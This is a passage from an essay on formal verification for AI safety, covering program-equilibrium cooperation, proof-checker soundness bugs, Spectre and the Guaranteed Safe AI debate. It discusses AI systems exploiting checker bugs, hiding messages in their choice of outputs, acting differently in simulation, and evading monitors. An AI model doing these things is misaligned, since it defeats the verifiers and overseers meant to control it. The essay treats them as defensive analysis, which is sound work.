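The earlier formula for the rate of defection in use is $\sum_s w_s d_s$. BEAVER's kind of bound limits $d_s$, the chance of a violation in one situation $s$, for a rule that someone can write down. C³LLM and Lumos limit the whole sum for a stated set of weights $w_s$. None of the three limits the largest $d_s$ over every text an attacker could write.

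*Containment Verification* concludes that no method that works on the model itself can give a universal guarantee. This fairly describes the methods now available for large language models, but it is too strong as a general principle, because a robustness proof is about the network itself and covers every input in a specified set.

### Why nobody can yet specify "will not defect"

Even if a verifier could handle a language model of any size, someone would still have to specify what to prove, and "will not defect" has no accepted definition in terms of a network's inputs and outputs.

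One difficulty is that whether an action counts as defection depends on what other people are relying on. The two driving models that failed to clear a path for an ambulance had learned opposite conventions. Other drivers expect a car to move to the right in one country but are obstructed by it in another, even if the camera image and the steering command are identical. A specification for driving could include the local convention as an input, but one for an agent that does general office work would have to include every promise, law and custom that somebody might be relying on.

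The output also doesn't show why the agent acted. A payment to the wrong account looks the same whether the agent misread a digit or pursued its own goal. The cause matters for predicting what the agent will do next, because an agent with its own goal may wait for a larger payment to divert. A definition based on outputs alone can forbid both payments, but only if it specifies which account is wrong.

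Another possible definition, based on the beliefs in the satellite program, is that the agent never does anything it believes to be a defection. To apply this definition to a neural network, a verifier would need to know which patterns of numbers inside the network count as that belief, for every possible input. Researchers can find patterns that often accompany particular statements, but there is no accepted definition of belief in a network that is exact enough for a proof.

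Narrower requirements are easier to state precisely. For example, a verifier could in principle prove that the network never requests a payment to anyone who isn't on the list. But a guard can enforce the same rule with a few lines of checked code, without anyone having to understand the network. For many software agents, the requirements people know how to formalise are the ones that least need a proof about the model. A proof about the model is more valuable when blocking an output would come too late or leave no safe alternative, as can happen in a moving vehicle.

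### Programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "cooperate" and "defect" are the only moves, so defection is easy to define. If the players are programs that can read each other's code before they move, each may be able to prove what the other will do. This can make cooperation possible even in a single round.

A simple way to use the code is to cooperate only if the other program is an exact copy. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, cite the objection that this is too fragile for practical use. Two programs that behave identically would defect against each other if one of them had an extra blank line.

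FairBot is more flexible. It searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and otherwise defects. It therefore cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, because a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that the proof each one is searching for exists. Unlike the two programs in the section on contracts that kept their numbers at 0 forever, they don't get stuck, because each looks for a proof instead of waiting for the other to move.

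#### Why two FairBots cooperate

Write $\mathrm{Prov}(p)$ for "the statement $p$ has a proof" in a fixed formal system, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. Löb's theorem is:

$$\text{if the system proves } \mathrm{Prov}(p) \Rightarrow p, \text{ then it proves } p$$

Let $a$ be the statement that FairBot A cooperates and $b$ the statement that FairBot B cooperates. Ignoring limits on time and memory, their code implies

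$$a \Leftrightarrow \mathrm{Prov}(b), \qquad b \Leftrightarrow \mathrm{Prov}(a)$$

Now take $p$ to be "$a$ and $b$", meaning that both cooperate.

1. Suppose "$a$ and $b$" has a proof.
2. Then $a$ has a proof, and so does $b$.
3. A cooperates because $b$ has a proof, and B cooperates because $a$ has one.
4. So "$a$ and $b$" is true.

These steps use only the programs' code and basic facts about proofs, so the formal system can prove $\mathrm{Prov}(p) \Rightarrow p$. By Löb's theorem, it also proves $p$. Each FairBot then finds a proof that the other cooperates, so it cooperates.

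Löb's theorem can seem like a trick, because "if $p$ has a proof, then $p$ is true" sounds harmless for any $p$. Its own proof uses a sentence $L$ that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if $L$ has a proof, then $p$":

1. Suppose $L$ has a proof. Then "if $L$ has a proof, then $p$" also has one.
2. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that $L$ has a proof.
3. Together, these give a proof of $p$.
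4. By the theorem's premise, $p$ follows.
5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if $L$ has a proof, then $p$. That is what $L$ states, so the system has now proved $L$.
6. Since $L$ has a proof, step 5 gives $p$.

#### Limited searches

A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point. Critch and colleagues study a version of FairBot called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which looks only at proofs of up to $k$ characters. They show that no opponent can exploit it, whatever the value of $k$. DUPOC cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates, and if the proof system is sound, the opponent does. A version of Löb's theorem that accounts for proof length implies that two copies of DUPOC also cooperate with each other when $k$ is large enough.

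The program's default action when it finds no proof matters. CUPOD, the mirror image of DUPOC, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. With $k = 10$, it cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof of defection fits into ten characters, but with $k$ at a billion it finds the proof and defects. If a single defection by the opponent would be ruinous, DUPOC's default of defecting is safer.

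Two CUPODs with unlimited proof searches defect against each other, even though CUPOD looks more trusting than FairBot. The argument is the same as for FairBot, with "defects" in place of "cooperates". If "both defect" had a proof, each would find it and defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

The version of DUPOC that Critch and colleagues analyse tries every string of characters in alphabetical order, which would be far too slow for any proof of realistic length. Practical provers search more efficiently. A program designed to get others to cooperate could also supply the proof, so that they only have to check it.

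FairBot also gives the owners of other programs a reason to cooperate. With the payoffs from the first section, a program that provably cooperates with FairBot gets 3, while one that defects gets 1 because FairBot defects too. No program can get the payoff of 5 by defecting while FairBot cooperates, so an owner who knows the other side runs FairBot gains nothing by secretly preferring defection, provided the owner has to show the code that will really run.

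#### What has to be true first

The published program must be the one that actually plays. A dishonest player could publish FairBot's code but run a program that always defects. An opponent that really runs FairBot would prove that the published code cooperates, then cooperate and lose. The theorem would still be true of the published code, even though a different program made the move. Some processors can sign a record of the software they have loaded, which helps if the other side trusts the chip and its manufacturer. The program must also control the actual move, and its owner must have no way to override it.

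The other condition is that the code is readable, meaning that someone can use it to prove how the program will act. Today's learned agents don't meet this condition. Many leading AI companies keep their models' parameters secret. Even if they published them, a reader would see billions of numbers and a short program that multiplies them, with no practical way to prove that the agent will cooperate.

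An agent can also simulate the other agent to see what it does. If both agents do this, A simulates B, which simulates A, and so on without end. Critch and colleagues mention a method by Caspar Oesterheld in which each program has a small chance of cooperating immediately and otherwise copies what its opponent does in a simulation, so the chain eventually stops. This method needs no proof about billions of parameters, but it requires that the agent behave the same way in a simulation as in the real game, which is doubtful for agents that can recognise tests.

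Companies that use learned agents could leave the final decision to programs written by people. Suppose one company is buying data from another. The learned agents negotiate the price, and then each side uses a short program that releases the payment or the data only if it can prove that the other program will release its part too. Both companies can read these programs, even if they can't understand the agents. They still need assurance that these are the programs running and that the money and data can't move any other way. The buyer would also have to inspect the data, since a proof that a file will arrive doesn't show that its contents are worth the price.

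## Where verified guarantees fail: specification, model, hardware and proof checker

Whether a better proof would prevent a loss depends on where the fault lies, as two cryptocurrency disasters illustrate.

### The specification

The DAO was a venture-capital fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a public ledger that many computers maintain. A few months after its launch in 2016, attackers took about $50 million from it. The program sent money to an investor before reducing the investor's recorded balance. On Ethereum, the recipient can be another program, which runs as soon as the money arrives. The attackers' program immediately requested another withdrawal, before the balance was reduced.

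Suppose an attacker has deposited 10 in a fund that holds 100. Every request finds a recorded balance of 10, so the fund pays out 10 again and again until it is empty. Write $d$ for the deposit, $w$ for the amount withdrawn and $b$ for the recorded balance. The fund needs the invariant

$$w + b \le d$$

If the fund pays first, $w$ rises to 10 while $b$ is still 10, so the invariant is false when the attacker's program runs. Reducing $b$ first keeps the invariant true. For a similar reason, the program that enforced the payment agent's spending limit updated its total before paying.

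A proof attempt would have got stuck at this step, and might have prevented the theft, but only if the model let the recipient run code during a payment. If the model had treated each payment as one indivisible step, the faulty program would have passed verification. Most of Ethereum's users eventually repaired the damage by switching to an altered ledger that returned the money.

Terra, a 2018 system for issuing digital currencies, collapsed even though its code had no bug. One of its currencies, UST, was supposed to be worth a dollar but wasn't backed by dollars. Instead, anyone could exchange one UST for a dollar's worth of a second currency, LUNA, which the program created on the spot. If UST fell to 98 cents, traders could buy it, exchange it and gain two cents, and their buying would push the price back up.

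This works only while somebody wants the LUNA. In 2022 holders of UST lost confidence and rushed to exchange it. The program created more LUNA, which lowered its price, so each further exchange had to create even more. Exchanging a million UST creates 20,000 LUNA at a price of $50, but 100 million at a price of one cent. The crash wiped out $45 billion of market value in under a week.

An engineer could have proved that exchanging $u$ UST at a LUNA price of $p$ always creates $u/p$ LUNA, and the theorem would have stayed true throughout the collapse. But holders cared about being able to sell UST for a dollar, which depends on what other people will pay. Trying to prove that would at least have forced someone to state the assumption that buyers would always want enough LUNA, though stating it would not have made it true. The holders who sold weren't necessarily attackers. Fear that others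 would sell was reason enough to sell first, as it was in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a ruinous payoff for the lone cooperator.

### The code around the proof

Faults also occur where verified software interacts with the rest of the system. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes that store data on several servers and keep the copies consistent. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and testing it with faulty networks and disks.

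| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and clients | 11 | The server reads one request as two |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption makes a tool approve an incorrect program |
| Specifications and their tests | 2 | The server may carry out a repeated request twice |
| The verified protocols themselves | 0 | |

In the first example, a client could hide a second command inside the name of the item it requested. The server then sent two answers to one request. The client took the first, and the second stayed in the queue, so each later request got the answer to the one before it. Someone who asked for item 1 received item 2, and someone who then asked for item 2 received item 1. If a payment program looked up account balances this way, it could read another customer's balance and approve a payment from an empty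 account, even though the verified part had correctly handled every command it received.

Another bug occurred because a server's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the server used a network protocol that can lose or repeat messages. A repeated old update could overwrite a newer one. The theorem about the algorithm was true, but this server didn't satisfy the theorem's assumption.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols and found none, although their review of unverified systems found many, even in mature ones. Three systems and 16 bugs are too few for the exact proportions to mean much, but the result is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied. It also suggests that testers can start with the connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools, which typically came to only a few hundred lines. The team built a toolkit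 for testing these parts that detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but it might do worse on new systems because they designed it after finding these bugs.

Both bugs in the verified compression program mentioned earlier also lay outside what the proofs covered, according to the tester whom jmason.ie quotes.

### The hardware

Fonseca and colleagues left hardware out of their study, but it can defeat a proof even if all the software is right. In January 2018 researchers published Spectre, an attack that affects most modern processors. Suppose a program keeps a table of 16 public numbers near a secret, and contains the instruction "if $i$ is below 16, read entry $i$". In a model that runs instructions strictly in order, this instruction can never read the secret. A real processor saves time by guessing the result of a check and carrying on before it knows the answer, which an attacker can exploit:

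1. The attacker sends valid values of $i$ many times, so the processor starts to predict that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker then sends a value that points to the secret. The processor guesses wrongly and reads it. If the program's next instruction uses that number to look something up, the processor also loads a memory location that depends on the secret.
3. The check fails and the processor discards its results, but a copy of the loaded location stays in its cache, a small, fast memory.
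4. The attacker times how long it takes to read each possible location. The fastest one reveals the secret.

A one-byte secret has only 256 possible values, so an attacker needs to time access to only 256 memory locations to find it. The theorem still holds in the model, where no result depends on the secret, but the model has no cache or clock and so cannot represent this leak. seL4's developers acknowledge this gap in their proof.

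Researchers can add timing to a model. Let $\ell(p,s)$ be everything an attacker could measure when the program runs with public input $p$ and secret $s$. The program is free of such leaks if

$$\ell(p,s) = \ell(p,s') \quad \text{for every } p,\, s \text{ and } s'$$

It is hard to know what $\ell$ should include because manufacturers don't publish every technique their processors use. They also add new ones, so a proof for one processor may not hold for its successor.

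An attacker can also make hardware violate its specification. Repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change the contents of neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer that researchers described in 2014.

### The proof checker

A soundness error in a proof checker lets it accept an invalid proof of a false statement. One such error is enough to "prove" anything, including that a faulty payment program is safe, because every statement follows from a contradiction. This matters more now that AI writes 600,000-line proofs that nobody reads, because only the checker examines them.

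In 2026 Tristan Stérin had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 search proof assistants for bugs, and it found seven soundness errors in Rocq, the checker used for the proofs about open-source libraries. The errors were in Rocq's code and give no reason to doubt the underlying logic, and developers fixed them. Software distributors now treat such errors as security problems. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) tracks one in the part of Rocq that prevents paradoxical definitions. Red Hat reported it in August and closed it in October after new packages fixed it.

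A similar problem occurred in Lean, the proof assistant behind the Cedar proofs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the error. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour, according to the account quoted in skybrian-links.exe.xyz's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

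#### Checking the checker

A Lean proof can go through several separately written checkers, including nanoda, and a false proof has to pass all of them to be accepted. The table lists some of the errors fixed in July (Lean, 2026) and August (Lean, 2026).

| Error in Lean's main checker | Would nanoda catch a false proof that uses it? |
|---|---|
| Missing check on some complicated data types (July) | Yes, unless the proof also exploits a separate bug in nanoda |
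| Faulty test of whether something is a proposition (August) | No |
| Unsafe reuse of earlier results about equality (August) | Yes |
| Memory corruption when a counter overflows (August) | Yes |

The equality error involved Lean's checker, which sometimes returns "not equal" only because it can't establish that two expressions are equal. To save time, the checker stored its positive results and combined them, so after finding that A equals B and B equals C, it accepted that A equals C. If it had compared A and C first, it might have returned "not equal". An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to construct two different proofs of a contradiction.

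If two checkers each wrongly pass an honest but mistaken proof one time in 10,000, and their errors are independent, both will pass it one time in 100 million. This calculation doesn't apply to deliberate cheating. Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit one bug in Lean and a different one in nanoda, so an attacker who knows a bug in each may succeed every time. The case in the second row of the table is worse, because both checkers contained the same mistake. Extra checkers help most when different people write them in different ways, for the same reason that using different models helps a group of agents tolerate defectors.

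Developers can also prove a checker correct, but that proof needs a checker too. The proof also has to assume that the logic is consistent, which, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent logic of this strength can prove about itself. Checker errors are easy to repair afterwards, because once developers fix the bug, anyone can rerun the old proofs and see which ones fail. But this doesn't help if the system has already acted on a false proof.

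#### When the compiler joins the trusted base

A proof can also rely on software beyond the checker. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, exploited a Lean function that extracts part of a text. When asked for one byte at an astronomically distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole original. Combining the two results "proved" that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Fermat's theorem followed from this contradiction in a few lines, compared with 13 million in Anthropic's genuine Lean proof.

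The proof used a Lean option that accepts the results of compiled code, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. Lean's main checker had no error. The option adds an axiom, which appeared in Lean's list of every axiom the proof depends on. A company that accepts proofs from an AI agent should therefore inspect this list automatically, as well as checking that the proof passes.

### Checking assumptions while the system runs

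Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, identify three assumptions behind most proofs about machines that combine software with motion. All three can fail when the machine learns or works among other agents:

- The system already has the relevant facts in symbolic form, such as the positions of all obstacles, at least within some error.
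- The designer has a complete model of what every agent might do. The model can leave choices open but must not omit any.
- The designer knows the physics well enough to predict how each action will affect safety.

The earlier sections on perception and on other agents covered failures of the first two. The third is the easiest to check during operation, because the model predicts something measurable, which a runtime monitor compares with what happens.

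One of the paper's examples is a car approaching a stop sign. The car travels at speed $v$, can accelerate at up to $A$, brakes at $b$, and may choose again every $\epsilon$ seconds. It may accelerate only if its distance $D$ from the sign satisfies

$$D \;\ge\; \frac{v^2 + (A+b)(A\epsilon^2 + 2\epsilon v)}{2b}$$

With $v = 20$ m/s, $A = 2$ m/s², $b = 5$ m/s² and $\epsilon = 0.5$ s, the limit is about 54.4 metres. A car that starts accelerating at exactly this distance reaches 21 m/s, then brakes and stops at the sign.

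Now suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². After half a second of braking, the model predicts a speed of 18.5 m/s, but the monitor measures 19 m/s and raises the alarm. By then the sign is 34 metres away and the car needs 45 metres to stop, so it overshoots by 11 metres even though the alarm is correct.

Detection is useful only if it leaves time to act. If $t_d$ is the time from the failure to the alarm, $t_r$ the time the response needs, and $t_h$ the time from the failure to the harm, the system needs

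$$t_d + t_r < t_h$$

The car could have started braking in time if it had tested its brakes earlier. If the monitor had noticed weak braking at the previous sign, it could have put $b = 4$ into the formula, which raises the limit to about 65.4 metres.

#### After an assumption has failed

When an assumption fails, the monitor can still switch the system to a mode whose safety rests on other assumptions. If it detects an unknown account writing to the payment program's approvals file, it can stop all payments. Even before it does, the daily spending limit still holds because the proof of that limit doesn't depend on the file. The fallback has to be independent of the assumption most likely to fail. For example, switching a car to a program that only brakes is less helpful if the brakes have failed.

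A monitor can also preserve records, warn other firms that run the same software, and limit further losses, but it can't recall a payment. It may also fail to detect a failure. If a thief uses the finance officer's password, every write to the file looks legitimate. An agent planning a single large defection may likewise leave nothing for a monitor to detect until the loss has happened. Sometimes the alarm itself does harm. A public warning that demand for LUNA was too weak to support UST could have started a run on UST.

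Fulton and colleagues also consider letting the system repair its model. Steering the machine back towards the predicted behaviour sometimes works for small, occasional errors, but the researchers don't consider this very principled. They prefer that the system work out why its prediction was wrong, build a better model and derive new control software with a new proof. In an exploratory experiment, a program that knew only which actions it could take learned their effects and produced much better safety rules than those its designers had assumed. But the new proof is only as reliable as the new model, and a model learned from an agent's past behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do if it may be about to behave differently.

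### The dispute over the physical world

The failures so far involve software, computers and fairly simple motion. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed something more ambitious in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how actions affect the part of the world that matters;
- a safety specification, which defines unacceptable outcomes and may set a limit on their probability;
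- a verifier, which checks a proof that a proposed action or controller satisfies the specification in the world model.

A powerful AI system can be restricted to proposing actions, such as a schedule for an electricity grid, with a proof attached. The schedule takes effect only if the verifier accepts it. A monitor then compares the grid with the world model and switches to a backup controller if they diverge. This design doesn't require anyone to understand the AI system itself. But the system may be writing proofs for its own benefit, so it could exploit the checker errors described above to get a schedule accepted that should have been rejected.

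The AI could also hide a message in its choice among acceptable schedules. If 1,000 schedules are acceptable, each answer can carry about 10 bits. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the AI can only give that solution or decline. A looser requirement would limit how much information the choice can carry.

Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, have criticised the approach, while Ammann and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro have defended it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that the weights of large models are intractable to reason about. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that the proposal needs proofs about the world model instead. Hatfield-Dodds also objects that this only shifts the difficulty to showing that the world model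 matches the world.

#### Incomplete science

Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, so a proof can cover only a rough approximation of reality. He compares the proposal with the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified that bugs in the software would not make it fail, but they did not verify that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

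Omohundro answers that known physics already covers everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers have formal models for each of their fields. The first point doesn't meet the objection, because someone can know the laws that govern every particle in a body without being able to calculate what a virus will do to it. His second point is better, because engineers can't redesign human biology but can design a machine so that its safety is easy to prove, as the seL4 team did with its kernel.

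Ammann replies that a world model needs to be sound, not exact. For example, it can put a temperature below 50 degrees without specifying the value. This answers the objection in principle, and the rule for following cars works the same way. In practice, it requires a model with bounds wide enough to be true but still narrow enough to prove something. Hatfield-Dodds considers finding one implausible for the safety properties that matter.

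In her own example, she suggests guaranteeing that a virus can't infect people by checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, instead of simulating a whole body. She accepts that this would also rule out some useful gene therapies. But Dickson had already pointed out that a DNA sequence can do harm in other ways, such as when someone inserts it directly into a cell with gene-editing tools. A model that covers only entry by a virus may therefore be sound for infection but not for the broader claim about harm.

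#### Initial conditions

Even a perfect theory needs data about the starting state. Dickson cites a project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

Ammann responds that only an exact prediction needs exact data. Omohundro offers the example of a weight on a spring. If its mass is $m$, its speed $v$, the spring's stiffness $k$ and its displacement $x$, its energy is

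$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$$

Without friction or outside forces, $E$ never changes, so if it starts below some limit $E_0$, $|x|$ will always stay below $\sqrt{2E_0/k}$. We can conclude this without measuring the position or simulating the motion.

This reply is logically sound, since an invariant can replace a great deal of data. It is most useful for engineered systems such as power grids and vehicles, where engineers know suitable invariants. Nobody has a comparable invariant for the human brain, and a model that allowed for every possible brain state would probably allow every possible reaction too. The objection therefore still applies to threats that work through people's minds.

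#### Specifications nobody can write

It is hard to specify that a chatbot never spreads misinformation. Dickson notes that a genuine photograph can mislead out of context, and that the chatbot's developer can't know where its answers will end up. Similarly, a program might send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database. Proving that this never happens would require a model of every database the program might reach.

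Ammann concedes that the approach does not seem promising for chatbots and other systems that work in open-ended natural language. For other systems, she proposes specifying which states are acceptable in one setting, which is easier than formalising human values. The controller may only need to ensure that a backup can still recover from the controller's next few steps.

Omohundro would verify the database itself. Its owner knows what it is supposed to do, so the proof does not have to anticipate every program that might attack it. The proof must also hold against attackers the owner has never heard of, which is the kind of result Chlipala's argument describes. This is a real answer, but only for systems that somebody has verified. Omohundro expects a difficult transition in which older systems remain open to attack, possibly with great loss of life.

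#### Probabilities instead of certainty

Dickson says that engineers who model bridges or drones produce estimates, and that an estimate is much less interesting than a guarantee. If a DNA synthesis machine makes a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time, nobody will call it safe. Ammann calls this a false choice, because a proof can establish an upper limit on a probability. If $M$ is a set of models that might describe the world, the verifier could require

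$$\max_{m \in M} P_m(\text{harm}) \le \delta$$

That is stronger than an estimate from a single model, since it holds for the worst model in the set. But the true model may lie outside the set. If the chance of that is at most $\mu$, the overall risk satisfies only

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \delta + \mu$$

With $\delta$ at one in a billion and $\mu$ at one in 100, the total is still about one in 100. The proof establishes $\delta$, while $\mu$ comes from experiments and judgement. Ammann therefore refutes the claim that anything short of certainty is a mere estimate, but gives up the certainty promised in some earlier proposals.

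She adds that a guarantee can cover a short period, after which the system must pass verification again or shut down. This should reduce $\mu$, because the world has less time to drift away from the model. The specification must then require that the system can still recover at the end of each period. Otherwise, the system could meet the specification in every period and still end up in a state from which it can't recover.

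Hatfield-Dodds objects that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The objection is fair against an unconditional guarantee, but it fails against a conditional one because the monitor checks whether the condition holds.

#### Narrow domains

Hatfield-Dodds's strongest objection is that advocates describe closed, well-understood domains when explaining how the method could work, but the dangers of general AI when explaining why it is necessary. He also doubts that restricting AI to narrow tools would last, because a user can turn a tool into an agent by asking it in a loop which action to take next.

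Ammann accepts that the approach is narrow. She lists electrical grids, supply chains and research processes as good candidates, and argues that many separate applications could add up to broad protection, particularly if they secure the infrastructure a hostile AI would attack. This changes the claim from making powerful AI safe to making some of its targets harder to damage. The narrower claim is more believable and still valuable, but a general agent outside the verified domains remains as dangerous as before.

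#### Is this the machine in the proof?

Dickson raises another problem, which affects even the narrow version. The owner of a DNA synthesizer can check a proof about its design without knowing whether the machine itself matches that design. Ammann suggests cryptographic records that tie a proof to a particular system, and agrees that the hardware must also resist tampering. A service that runs on someone else's computers would be even harder to inspect.

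Since this exchange, AI has changed the part of the argument about proving theorems. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026, and the proofs of Fermat's theorem and of the open-source libraries support that forecast. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proving. He doubted the modelling and specification, and most of the human work in recent projects has gone into those two tasks.

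### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas was supposed to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and ends in late 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work with mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy and clinical trials, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

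In late 2025, ARIA dropped its plan to spend £18 million on training specialised AI systems to use its tools, and moved the money to the tools themselves. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) attributes the change to the speed of progress in frontier AI. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme concentrates instead on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

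ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* also reports that the agency cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical applications, although first-round projects could finish. One of those projects studied pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the supply process and identified promising uses. By mid-2026 it was working with companies to build and test AI systems for those uses.

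These are useful preparations, but they don't demonstrate an AI system running a physical operation under a proven limit on harm. Hatfield-Dodds had said he would love to see such a demonstration, and that papers would not persuade him. ARIA's stated reasons for changing the plan concern the pace of AI and where its money would do most good, so the change doesn't show that he was right about feasibility. The programme will now put less effort into the disputed claim and more into software, where the case for proof was already strongest.

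Ammann's thesis treats several of the critics' points as open research problems. One is how someone who didn't produce a proof can know that it applies to the system in front of them. Another is how people can review specifications and assumptions when fleets of AI agents write the proofs. The programme's 2026 funding call, open until 1 July, had one track for teams that build and verify security-critical components and another for teams that evaluate those components as adversaries.
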